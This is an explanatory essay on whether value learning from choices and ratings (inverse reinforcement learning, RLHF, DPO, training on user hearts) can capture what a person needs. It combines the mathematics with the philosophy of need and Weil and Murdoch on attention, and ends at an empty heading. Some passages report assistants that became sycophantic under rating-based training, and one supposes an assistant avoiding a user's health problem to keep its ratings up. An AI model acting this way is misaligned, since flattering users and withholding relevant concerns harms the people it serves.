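# Can value learning from choices or ratings capture what a person needs?

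## How machines learn values from choices and ratings

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer a machine's goals from evidence about people, instead of having a programmer specify them. The evidence is usually simple, such as what people choose, which of two answers they think is better, or whether they press a thumbs up. Engineers have used value learning to train simulated robots, recommendation feeds and most of the well-known chat assistants, and it works well for producing answers that people like. A separate question is whether it can also find and supply what a particular person needs as well as someone who attends closely to that person could. Philosophers were arguing about parts of that question long before chat assistants existed.

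Suppose Tom is 71 and recently widowed. Each evening he asks an assistant for a quick recipe for one, and he gives his highest ratings to short, cheerful replies. A new medicine is spoiling his appetite, and he doesn't know that he needs someone to review it. He also needs company at meals but no longer wants it. Both are needs in the sense that his well-being will fall below a certain threshold without them, whatever he wants or knows.

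A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Economists call it a revealed preference when they infer it from what the person chooses, as when Tom picks the omelette over the stew, and a stated preference when the person reports it in words, as when Tom types that he likes things simple. A rating is a score, or a thumbs up or down, for one answer or experience on its own. Preference learning covers any method that infers what to aim for from choices, statements or ratings. Many of these methods train a reward model, which predicts a score for how much people would prefer each answer.

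### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the algorithm is given the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

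In rough outline, the system logs the situations a person was in and what the person did. It proposes a reward function, works out what behaviour would be best under that function, and compares the result with the log. Then it adjusts the function until the logged behaviour is the best available under it, or close to the best. Suppose Tom is in his kitchen at six each evening and could cook something quick, cook something slow, or ring a friend and eat out. The log shows that he cooks something quick. A reward function that fits this log will put a high value on speed and a low value on company.

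Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because no action then beats any other. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. Later work relaxed the assumption that people always pick the best option. The leading version, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), is maximum causal entropy, which belongs to a family of "noisily rational" models. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the family's usual form, in which the probability that a person makes a choice is proportional to exp(β × the choice's expected utility). The person chooses at random when β is zero and picks the best option more reliably as β grows.

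### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can do the task. Often people can only recognise a good performance, and nobody can show a simulated robot of inhuman shape how to do a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking people to compare. Their system ran three processes at once:

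1. The robot acted, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicted.
2. Software cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the robot's behaviour and sent them to a contractor, who marked one as better, called them equal or said that the two could not be compared.
3. A second algorithm refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

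Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach the backflip.

To turn comparisons into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let r_A and r_B be the rewards of two answers. The probability that a person picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With only two options, this is the noisily rational model again, with β absorbed into the units of reward. Suppose the assistant shows Tom a short reply and a long one 100 times, and he picks the short one 73 times. The reward gap that best fits his choices is the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), or about 1.0. Putting 1.0 back into the formula gives a 0.73 probability that he picks the short reply. Chess ratings work the same way, and on the Elo scale the short reply would be rated about 170 points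 higher than the long one.

An even split would give a gap of zero, and 90 picks out of 100 would give 2.2. If Tom chose the short reply every time, no finite gap would fit best, since a larger one would always fit slightly better. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however far apart the two options are. With that assumption, Tom's 73 picks imply a gap of about 1.13 instead of 1.0. The learned gap therefore depends on a guess about how often people answer at random as well as on Tom's choices.

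The formula also uses only the gap between two rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0 predict exactly the same choices as rewards of 6 and 5. Engineers fix the zero point by convention, and nothing on the scale marks the level at which an answer is good enough. This makes the scale an odd fit for needs, which concern whether a life falls below a threshold.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general-purpose language models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the language model to imitate and then ranked between four and nine of its replies to each prompt. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs for comparison. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce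 replies that scored well, with a penalty for replies that strayed too far from those it would have given before this stage. The contractors preferred the replies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank replies to other people's requests. They told the contractors to do their best to infer what the user had intended, and they acknowledge that the guess could be wrong. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is high for this kind of work but still leaves more than one pair in four in dispute. A contractor who sees only Tom's request for a quick recipe knows nothing else about him and may miss what he needs. But a contractor who has nursed elderly patients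 might well prefer the reply that asks whether he has been eating less lately, which Tom himself would rate lower because he would find it fussy.

### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is fiddly to run, so many developers now use a shortcut. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the language model can serve as its own reward model.

Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives reply y to some prompt, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the starting model. RLHF maximises reward minus β times a measure of drift (this β sets the strength of the penalty, and is a different quantity from the one in the choice model). Mathematicians already knew the exact solution:

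π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless in practice. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The Bradley-Terry formula only needs the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels:

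r_A − r_B = β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))

A computer can calculate every remaining term. Training then adjusts the model until this difference, put into the Bradley-Terry formula, predicts the choices in the data. Each step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the steps are larger when the model ranks the rejected reply higher. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues' method matched or beat RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

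Tom's numbers show how much the penalty matters. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the short reply and the long one. With β at 1, the ideal trained model favours the short reply by 73 to 27, just as Tom does. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds become (73/27)^10, or about 21,000 to 1. The same calculation applies to RLHF, which has the same solution. Real training stops short of that ideal, but a person who liked the longer reply in more than a quarter of comparisons could still get a model that almost never writes one.

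### Training on users' own reactions

Paid comparisons are expensive and come from contractors, but companies that run popular assistants also collect many ratings from their users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on one such rating, the heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply.

Hearts are rare, about one for every thousand messages. The team built a set of a million examples, oversampling replies with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the set. Each reply was labelled 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so no reaction counted the same as dislike. The team then trained a reward model to estimate the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Reinforcement learning combined that estimate with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for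 safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons. The team tried giving hearts no weight, a small weight and a larger weight.

In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. The replies were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they scored lower on the helpfulness model. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

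The drop in follow-up questions matters for Tom, because a question at the end of a recipe is one of the easiest ways to discover that he leaves most of his dinner. However, the example of a follow-up question that Han and colleagues give is a stock offer of further help, and they did not report whether more searching questions declined at the same rate.

OpenAI similarly added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update four days after starting the release because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably contributed to the problem, alongside other changes in the same update.

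### What the data hold and what they leave out

The methods differ in their mathematics more than in their raw material.

| Method | What one record holds | Tom's version |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Situations, and the actions a person took in them | Six o'clock, the kitchen, a quick meal for one |
| Reward model or direct preference optimisation | A prompt, two replies, and which one somebody preferred | The recipe request, with the short reply marked above the long one |
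| Training on users' reactions | The conversation so far, one reply, and a thumb or heart (or none) | The request, the short reply, a thumbs up |

Several things that would matter to a friend of Tom's appear nowhere in these records:

- His reasons. He may like short replies because he is tired, because food no longer interests him, or because he has always liked short replies.
- His response to a reply that nobody showed him, such as one asking what tablets he takes.
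- Anything that happened after he put the phone down: whether he cooked, how much he ate, what he weighed by spring.
- Comparisons he could not make. When a contractor said that two clips could not be compared, Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of the database altogether.

The text of the conversation is a partial exception. If Tom types that everything tastes of metal lately, the record contains that sentence, and a capable assistant can act on it. Current assistants are trained on a great deal of text about medicines and appetite. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting the responses developers want from the wide range of knowledge and abilities a model already has. So the assistant may be able to raise the medicine with Tom, but the ratings influence whether it does, and on the evenings when he is rating, he rates a brisk omelette recipe higher.

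### How common the approach is, and what else goes into training

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Two readers assessed each paper against a list of questions. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences to represent values, while 9% used principles. About 87% used utility maximisation, which treats the goal as a quantity to make as large as possible, and 79% never defined or described what they meant by values.

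The way the team gathered the papers pushes the first of those figures up. They began with four well-known papers on training from human feedback or something close to it, including the ones by Christiano and by Ouyang, and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Work that cites the founding papers of preference learning will tend to use preference learning. The readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is not far above chance given how lopsided the answers were. The 82% is therefore decent evidence about one large and influential body of research up to 2024, and the 79% is weaker.

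Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, writes that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that matching preferences means matching values. She bases this claim on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue from how the methods work rather than from a count of systems.

Companies report training their models on more than choices and ratings. OpenAI lists several reward signals for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes starting with written principles and using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach the model how to apply them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report that accompanied the model's release in 2026, describes alignment work that runs from choosing text for the earliest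 stage of training to grading answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the values in a document it calls a constitution, and its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 also mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection". Developers also train on tasks that a program can check without relying on anyone's taste, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests.

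Checkable tasks would hardly help Tom, since no program can test whether a reply was the right one for a widower with a poor appetite. Written principles are more promising. A developer could write that an assistant should look out for a user's health even when the user has not asked, and a model that followed the rule might mention the medicine. But somebody has to judge which replies follow the rule. In the papers that Smart and colleagues read, researchers typically generated two replies and had a person or another language model pick the one that better met the researchers' criteria. The principle changes what the judge looks for, but the training data are still choices between pairs.

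### Finding, meeting and attending

The claim that ratings can "capture" what Tom needs could mean three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

To identify what Tom needs, a person or system would have to work out that he is eating badly because of a medicine, or that eating alone is harming him. Both needs are particular to his body and circumstances, so another man who asks for the same omelette may not have them.

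Meeting a need means acting so that the person gets what they need. Tom's need is met when a doctor or pharmacist has reviewed his medicines and made any necessary changes, and when he has people to eat with. An assistant could help meet a need it had never found. If it advised every older user to ask a pharmacist about any new medicine, Tom might go, and the advice would have worked even though the system hadn't singled him out. An assistant could also find a need and not help meet it. For example, it might infer from his messages that his appetite has dropped but avoid the subject because replies that raise it get fewer thumbs-up ratings.

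Attending is a relation to the person. Philosophers call it attention, a sustained, open regard for someone that can be corrected by what that person shows and says. A neighbour who sits with Tom in the evenings and listens to him may be attending to him as fully as anyone could without knowing that tablets can ruin an appetite. The pharmacy's computer may flag the new medicine as soon as someone enters Tom's age, but few people would call that paying attention to him.

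## What a need is and how it can be known

Tom needs eggs for his omelette, and he needs someone to review his medicine. He could get rid of the need for eggs by deciding to have soup, but he would still need the review whatever he ate. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, calls needs like the one for eggs goal needs, because they serve an aim that the person happens to have. Welfare needs, such as those for a toothbrush or a friend, are tied to a threshold of well-being.

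Some things, such as breakfast, usually meet both kinds of need. A machine can learn a good deal about goal needs from choices and ratings, because what people pick tends to reflect their aims. But as Colton points out, people have never thought of much of what they need, let alone made it a goal. Tom, for example, has never picked a medicine review because he has never thought of one.

### Wiggins's definition and its troubles

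Philosophers have mostly defined welfare needs through harm. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1958 that to say an organism needs a certain environment is "to say that it won't flourish unless it has it". Joel Feinberg wrote in 1973 that a person needs something if he will come to harm without it. David Wiggins, in his influential essay *Claims of Need*, thought that going without the thing must necessarily lead to harm.

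Wiggins explains need in terms of the futures that could realistically unfold from today. These futures must obey the laws of nature, be economically, technologically and politically conceivable, and avoid unacceptable acts. The last condition is why people need money for shoes even though they could steal a pair. A person needs something if there is some later time at which they are unharmed in at least one of these futures, and they have the thing in all of those where they are unharmed at that time.

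We can apply this definition to Tom, with next Easter as the later time. In one future, a pharmacist reviews his tablets and he eats properly again. In another, he forgets to renew the prescription and his appetite comes back. In a third, his body gets used to the drug. He reaches Easter unharmed in all three, but only one includes a review, so by this definition he doesn't need one. He needs only something less specific, such as for the drug to stop spoiling his appetite.

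Colton makes the same complaint with a traveller who wakes up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. Surely she needs warm clothes, and a campfire, and a dune buggy to drive to safety. But any one of them would save her, so none appears in every future in which she survives. His other objections also turn on cases:

- Someone must turn a key by noon to stop a bomb, but the key is too far away to arrive in time. To count this as a need, Wiggins has to admit futures in which the key somehow gets there. Futures in which the bomb fails to go off are no more far-fetched, and in those the person is fine without the key.
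- Whatever holds in every possible future counts as a need, even a triviality such as that every animal born a thousand years from now will be identical with itself. Nobody is better off for that.
- A painful dental check-up will hurt tomorrow, and tomorrow the patient is unharmed only if she skips it. The definition then implies that she needs to skip it.
- Wiggins never quite says what harm is. If it means being below some minimum level, nobody needs a drug that relieves most of a terrible pain but leaves the patient below the line.
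- People need to keep away from a bomb that has a 70% chance of exploding, although in some futures they walk right up to it and nothing happens.

### Colton's test

Colton's replacement compares two courses of events, one in which the person gets the thing and one in which they don't. The past stays as it was and events run on naturally from there. The person needs the thing if, with it, their life from now on would be

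1. less unsatisfactory for some stretch of time, and
2. better in total.

"Unsatisfactory" means below the threshold, wherever that is. The first condition separates needs from luxuries, which improve a life that is already going well enough. The second rules out skipping a dental check-up as a need, because skipping it spares the patient a bad day but leads to worse months. It also rules out drinking to forget one's sorrows.

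Colton handles risk by using expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. For something in the future, it must also already be highly probable that it will make this kind of difference when the time comes.

Suppose we could score Tom's life on a scale where 60 is satisfactory. Without a review, his next six months have an expected average of 45, allowing for the chance that his appetite recovers by itself. A review has a 70% chance of finding a substitute he can take, which would lift the average to 58. Otherwise it stays at 45. The expected average with a review is therefore 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 45 = 54.1. He needs the review because 54.1, though still unsatisfactory, is better than 45, and the review takes only a morning.

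He can need the review without needing to stop taking the drug. If the drug prevents strokes and nothing else would, stopping might improve his dinners but make his life worse overall. Stopping would then fail the second condition for being a need, while the review would still meet both.

The test also leads Colton to think that if you need a hammer and a nail to mend a chair but can't get a hammer, you don't need the nail, because it would do you no good. Invitations to dinner could work the same way. If Tom would turn down every invitation, he doesn't need another one, although he still needs to eat with people. Anyone who wants to help him has to work out which step would lead to him eating with people.

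Precautions are also hard to classify as needs. If you drank from one of two cups and then learned that one had held poison, but not which, you would say you needed an antidote. Colton replies that if your cup was the harmless one, you had no welfare need for the antidote, only a goal need, since you wanted better odds. So an assistant's advice that every older user ask a pharmacist about new tablets may be sensible for all of them, even though only some have a welfare need to ask.

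### Why "need" behaves differently from "want"

Suppose Tom does need to stop taking the drug, and the drug is the blue pill in his weekly box. Then he needs to stop taking the blue pill, even if he believes it is a vitamin and the white pill is causing the trouble.

Wanting, unlike needing, depends on how a person thinks of the thing. Tom can want to stop whatever is spoiling his food and also want to keep taking the blue pill, because he doesn't know that the pill is the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* describes a thirsty man who thinks H2O is a kind of rat poison. He wants water but not H2O, even though he needs H2O.

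The swap works only when the two descriptions pick out the same thing, and coincidence isn't enough. In the encyclopedia's example, an impresario needs more singers, and everyone who sings happens to dance too, but he doesn't need more dancers. Likewise, if all the neighbours who would eat with Tom happen to play bridge, it doesn't follow that he needs a bridge player.

This matters for preference learning because people judge options by how they are described. Tom might reject a reply that suggests asking the pharmacist about the blue pill but welcome one that suggests asking about whatever makes his food taste of metal, even though both lead to the same phone call. A reward model fitted to his answers would score that call low under the first description and high under the second.

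Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, distinguishes needs from wants by two conditions. What a person needs is a fact whether or not they are aware of it, and they can't simply decide to stop needing it. Wants and needs can still coincide. Some philosophers would define Tom's needs by what he would want if he knew all the facts, but he doesn't know all the facts when he rates replies.

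### Kinds of need

McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, first separates relative needs, which depend on somebody's goals, from absolute needs, which don't. Among absolute needs, people have vital needs because they are living things and agency needs because they deliberate and choose. Either sort can be universal, like the need for food, or particular, like one patient's need for dialysis. Particular needs come from a person's genes, surroundings and life history. Finally, McLeod divides needs by what happens if they go unmet. Neglect of existence needs soon kills, while neglect of other welfare needs does less harm.

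Tom's need for food is vital, universal and a matter of existence. His need for a medicine review is vital and particular, though for now the harm falls short of death. His need for company is harder to classify because it is both universal and particular. The philosopher David Braybrooke listed companionship among the needs that people share over the course of a life, but Tom lacks it at dinner, which he used to eat with his wife. Someone who knew only that Tom was human could guess that he needs food and company, but would have to know about his prescriptions and his evenings to see that he needs a medicine review and company at dinner.

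Other needs come from what a person cares about, and philosophers disagree about how much these needs matter. In *Necessity and Desire* (1984), Harry Frankfurt divided needs by their connection with desire. Some depend on a desire the person could drop, like Tom's need for eggs. Others depend on a desire the person can't drop, such as an addict's craving, or on no desire at all, like a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt held that only the needs a person can't escape have special moral weight, and he called a need that serves an optional end the person's "own concoction".

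Suppose Tom feels bound to keep up his late wife's roses, which takes more strength than he has on his present diet. Frankfurt could say that he is free to give them up. Fardell thinks there are some commitments a person is not free to give up, and that whatever they require is a real need even if nobody else shares it. If Fardell is right, Tom may have needs that no doctor could discover by examining him.

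### Whether people feel their needs

Shaw (2024), in *Needs as Causes*, remarks that it isn't obvious how we could investigate needs, either by observation, as with physical objects, or by introspection, as with experiences. But McLeod quotes four philosophers who hold that people simply feel them. Stampe says that someone growing faint for lack of oxygen feels the need for it. Hamilton describes a felt need as a physically felt lack or an emotional and ethical aspiration. White thinks a person can feel a need as they can feel a desire, and can also feel a need they don't have. Heller goes furthest, saying that we must treat as real every need that people feel to be real.

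McLeod thinks they have confused needs with the feelings that needs produce. Trees, for example, need water but feel nothing. The more telling argument is that if Al feels pain, he must be in pain, but if he feels thirsty, it doesn't follow that he needs a drink. He may be taking a medicine that causes thirst, or have a stomach injury that means he shouldn't drink. Conversely, Tom's medicine has taken away much of his hunger without changing his need for food.

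According to McLeod, we can know what someone needs in much the same way as a doctor diagnoses an illness. The doctor listens to the symptoms a patient reports, looks for signs in the patient's body and behaviour, and reasons from both using general knowledge. This knowledge comes from past cases. For example, gardeners have seen roses wilt without water, and the best explanation is that roses can't flourish without it.

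People learn about their own needs in the same way, by inference or because someone tells them. Someone with knee pain may know that something is wrong without knowing whether they need exercise or surgery. Sometimes the inference is so habitual that people don't notice it. A woman with a lung condition may know as soon as she is short of breath that she needs oxygen, but only because she or her doctor worked out the connection earlier.

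Stampe's fainting man is the hardest case for this view, because the feeling comes so directly from the lack. But people also feel faint when they stand up too fast, and the two feelings can be much alike, so McLeod's argument seems stronger.

This matters less than it first appears for deciding whose word should count. Hamilton appealed to felt needs partly to answer the charge that a politics of need is paternalistic, but White's version already allows that people can be mistaken. Even Heller's principle, which counts felt needs as real, doesn't rule out unfelt ones, so Tom could honestly report no need for company and still have one. If he felt a need to be left alone, Heller would have to count that too, and Tom would have two conflicting needs.

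McLeod treats a person's statement that he needs something as evidence that he does. In everyday matters it is usually the best evidence available, and when a friend says he needs a drink, it would be silly to ask for proof. But someone else may know of a need that the person is unaware of, or even one he believes he must not satisfy. This leaves open how often outsiders are right about such needs.

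Knowing what somebody needs also does not settle who should decide what to do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes James Griffin's example of a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which would benefit their health, and a library extension, which they value more. Griffin thought the choice should be theirs. Similarly, Tom could agree that a lunch club would do him good and still stay at home.

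If knowledge of needs comes from signs, reports and inference, then a machine with enough of them could in principle find a need that Tom can't feel. But a thumbs up on an omelette recipe is a report about the recipe rather than the rater's needs.

### The case against needs

Some philosophers think calling something a need justifies less than it seems to. Brian Barry argued in 1965 that a claim like "Tom needs a review" is incomplete until someone says what he needs it for. He thought that once we add "so that he can eat properly", the only interesting question is whether eating properly matters, and the idea of need adds nothing further. Antony Flew went further and tied needs to what people want, or would want if they were able to.

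Wiggins replied that, in the sense that matters, the purpose is already part of the word's meaning. It would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, allows the question "what for?" about every need, because asking it doesn't show that anyone's purposes create the need. If needs depend on purposes and only minds have purposes, then no plant would need water in a world without minds, which is hard to believe. If purposes include biological functions, then everything needed can be needed for something without depending on what anyone wants.

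Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, offers a simpler solution. "Need", like "must", picks out what is true in every possibility that meets a standard supplied by the context. Hillary needs 2,383 delegates by the rules of the election, and she needs water by the standard of her own welfare. This gives Barry half of what he wanted, since the word no longer has any moral authority of its own. It weakens Tom's position very little, because the standard in his case is his own welfare, and whether a review would serve it is still a matter of fact.

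Another suspicion is that needs are just wants that society has come to expect people to satisfy. Refrigerators and central heating, for example, were once luxuries. Ordinary usage gives this view some support. *Broad, subjective, relative* reports a survey in which participants strongly denied that basic needs must be objective or universal. But the paper acknowledges that they may have been thinking of the means of satisfying a need, such as sushi, rather than the need itself, such as food.

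That distinction is also the usual reply to the sceptic. People needed to keep warm long before they had radiators, and only the way they do it has changed. The sceptical view also doesn't fit the case of Tom's medicine well. He doesn't want a review, and nobody expects him to have one, because nobody has noticed the problem. His need for company is more open to the sceptic's objection, because a society that prized solitude might call his evenings peaceful.

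The threshold is the weakest point. Colton says he knows of no argument for putting it in one place rather than another. Fletcher thinks survival is too low a threshold and flourishing may be too high. In his example, Felipe's life is going splendidly until he catches an illness that won't kill him or take away his power to act, but will cause long periods of moderate pain and curtail his projects. Felipe seems right to say he needs a transplant, so the threshold can't be a bare minimum.

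Fletcher finds it more plausible to measure harm from the person's present level, so that people need whatever prevents a drop. This handles Felipe's case, but it would miss someone who has already dropped and stayed there, as Tom may have by the time anyone notices. Colton favours measuring harm from the level at which people ordinarily describe a life as going well. We wonder what a friend lacks when she calls her life "fair", but not when she says it is going well.

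On the invented scale, Tom needs the review if the threshold is 50 or 60, but not if it is 40, because his expected average without the review is 45. So for some people, the choice of threshold determines whether they count as needing something. *Medical need and health need* warns that when nobody has defined medical need clearly, well-resourced groups find it easier to get their claims accepted.

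The sceptic's point has limits. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* treats a need as a shortfall below some level and uses a placeholder for that level, so the analysis can go ahead before anyone has fixed it. Moving the level may change whether Tom's trouble counts as a need, but not how much better he would eat without the drug.

### What would show that Tom has these needs

If Colton is right, the evidence has to bear on how Tom's life would go with the thing and without it.

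Timing can help show whether the medicine is to blame. If his appetite faded within weeks of the first tablet, and other patients have reported the same effect, the drug is a plausible cause. Grief, bad teeth or an undiagnosed illness could also make him eat less, so someone would have to check for those too. The best evidence would be that he began to eat again after a doctor changed the tablet. It would be stronger still if he lost his appetite again on the old one, though few doctors would put him back on it just to be sure. The doctor would also have to know what the drug was for, in case the new one did that job less well. It takes all of this to show that he needs a different drug, but a decent chance of finding something is enough to show that he needs a review.

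A need for company is harder to test. Suppose his sister starts coming to dinner. Someone could compare how much he eats, how he sleeps and what he says about his days in the weeks when she comes and the weeks when she doesn't. But if she visits only when he sounds cheerful on the phone, her visits will look better for him than they are, so it would be better if she came every other Thursday, whatever his mood. The comparison would also have to run for a while, because the first few dinners might be miserable.

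Tom doesn't want company, but that proves little either way, because people can withdraw out of loneliness or out of a lasting preference for quiet. If he kept his weight up, slept well and carried on with the things he cared about over the following months, and the Thursdays made no difference, the most likely explanation would be that he is happy to eat alone.

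## Attention to another person in Simone Weil and Iris Murdoch

Somebody has to suspect that Tom needs company at dinner before anyone can test whether he does. His sister might ask how he is, hear "fine" and leave it there. Or she might notice that he used to tell her what he was cooking and has stopped. Simone Weil, a French philosopher who died in 1943, thought that few people could really look at someone in trouble, and she called this ability attention. Iris Murdoch, a British novelist and philosopher, borrowed the word from her in the 1960s and made it central to her account of moral life.

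### Weil on attention

Weil explained attention in an essay about schoolwork, *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies*, published in English in 1951, after her death. She says that when a teacher tells pupils to pay attention, they frown, hold their breath and stiffen their muscles, but two minutes later they can't say what they were paying attention to. For her, real attention is more like waiting. The pupil keeps what she knows within reach but doesn't force it on the problem, like a man on a mountain who looks ahead and is also aware of the forests below. Weil blames every wrong translation and absurd answer in geometry on seizing an idea too soon, which closes the mind to the right one.

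Weil values geometry mainly as training in the attention that prayer requires, but she thinks suffering people need the same attention from others. In one version of the Grail legend, the Grail belongs to the first person who asks its guardian, a king with a terrible wound, "What are you going through?" Weil thinks loving one's neighbour means being able to ask that question. The person who asks it sees the sufferer as an individual, not as a specimen of the category "unfortunate". She thinks pity and a warm heart aren't enough, and that most people who believe they have this capacity don't.

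Anyone who hears "widower, 71, lives alone" can suggest sensible things for Tom, such as a lunch club, a bereavement group or perhaps a dog. Weil would want the visitor to put these suggestions aside until Tom had described his evenings. A pharmacist could do this and still remember that some drugs spoil the taste of food, but she would let Tom finish before deciding that his medication was the problem.

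Asking people what is wrong may not get far, because people in trouble are often bad at saying it. Weil discusses this in *La Personne et le sacré* (translated as *Human Personality*), written in the last year of her life. When someone cries inwardly "Why am I being hurt?", she says, somebody is certainly harming them, but they are often mistaken about what the harm is and who is causing it. Those who suffer most also tend to be the least practised at putting things into words. She pictures a vagrant stammering before a magistrate who keeps making witty remarks. She also describes factory workers whose labour is crushing their souls, but whose representatives talk to them about wages. The workers go along with this partly because exhausted people find numbers a relief. Tom may find a thumbs-up button a similar relief at the end of the day.

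Weil's claim that the cry is infallible is too strong if we use the cry to find out what people need. McLeod's thirsty man, whose medicine makes him want a drink he doesn't need, shows that a feeling of lack can mislead. Weil partly allows for such cases. If the cry comes from a misunderstanding, she says, the injustice is that nobody explained things properly. But her account helps less when the person doesn't feel hurt. Tom thinks he eats small dinners because of his age, so a visitor who listened only for distress would hear none.

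### The mother-in-law

Murdoch's most famous example comes from *The Idea of Perfection*, which The Yale Review published in 1964. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. M is a very correct person and lets none of this show. Murdoch suggests imagining that the couple have emigrated, or that D has died, so that everything of interest happens in M's mind.

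M tells herself that she is old-fashioned, may be snobbish and is certainly jealous. She decides, "Let me look again," instead of settling into her grievance. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, cheerful rather than noisy, and delightfully youthful rather than childish. M still treats D exactly as well as she did before.

Murdoch thinks M has done something worthwhile, though nobody could have observed it. Murdoch used the example to argue against a view she found in the British philosophers Stuart Hampshire and R. M. Hare and, in another form, in Jean-Paul Sartre. On that view, a person is essentially a will that chooses, and thoughts matter morally only as preparation for action. Murdoch compares morality on this view to "a visit to a shop", in which the customer walks in free, inspects the goods and chooses.

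Murdoch's opponents could reply that M's change of mind means only that she would now say different things about D if she spoke frankly. Murdoch answers that this could be true of someone in whose mind nothing had happened in the meantime, whereas M has been struggling, for instance against the temptation to enjoy caricatures of D. Her opponents could add that such inner episodes are hazy and that nobody can check them. Murdoch agrees that people can be wrong about what they think and feel, but she denies that this makes M's effort unreal.

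### Where choices come from

Preference learning based on M's conduct would miss her change of mind, because her conduct would look the same throughout. If engineers had logged every letter and present that M sent to D, and fitted one reward function to the years before the change and another to the years after, the two functions would match. A survey that asked M to choose between descriptions of D might detect the change if she answered candidly, but it wouldn't show whether she had come to see D more clearly or had just persuaded herself to think better of D.

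This doesn't show that choices are poor evidence in general. Murdoch stipulates that M's behaviour stays the same, but most people in M's position would sooner or later reveal what they thought through their behaviour. She also accepts that the shop is a fair picture of much of life. When people pay a bill or make some other small, easy choice, she says, they are "anybody", acting for ordinary public reasons. Tom's choice between an omelette and a stew is probably like that.

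Murdoch argues more generally that people can choose only among the things they can see, and that how they see them depends on long habits of looking. By the time an important decision arrives, most of the choosing is already done. The philosopher Jack Samuel makes the same complaint about theories that begin with the choice, which he says leave out the continuing process that sets up the options, or "choice space".

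Suppose a neighbour keeps inviting Tom to supper, and Tom refuses because he takes it as charity. Over the winter he comes to see that the neighbour is lonely too, and in March he accepts. A system that learned from his refusals would have given company a low value. After March it would have to raise that value, conclude that he now expected a more pleasant evening, or attribute the earlier refusals to chance. His choices don't show which of these is right. Tom had got to know his neighbour better, which none of the three quite describes.

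### What kind of knowledge attention gives

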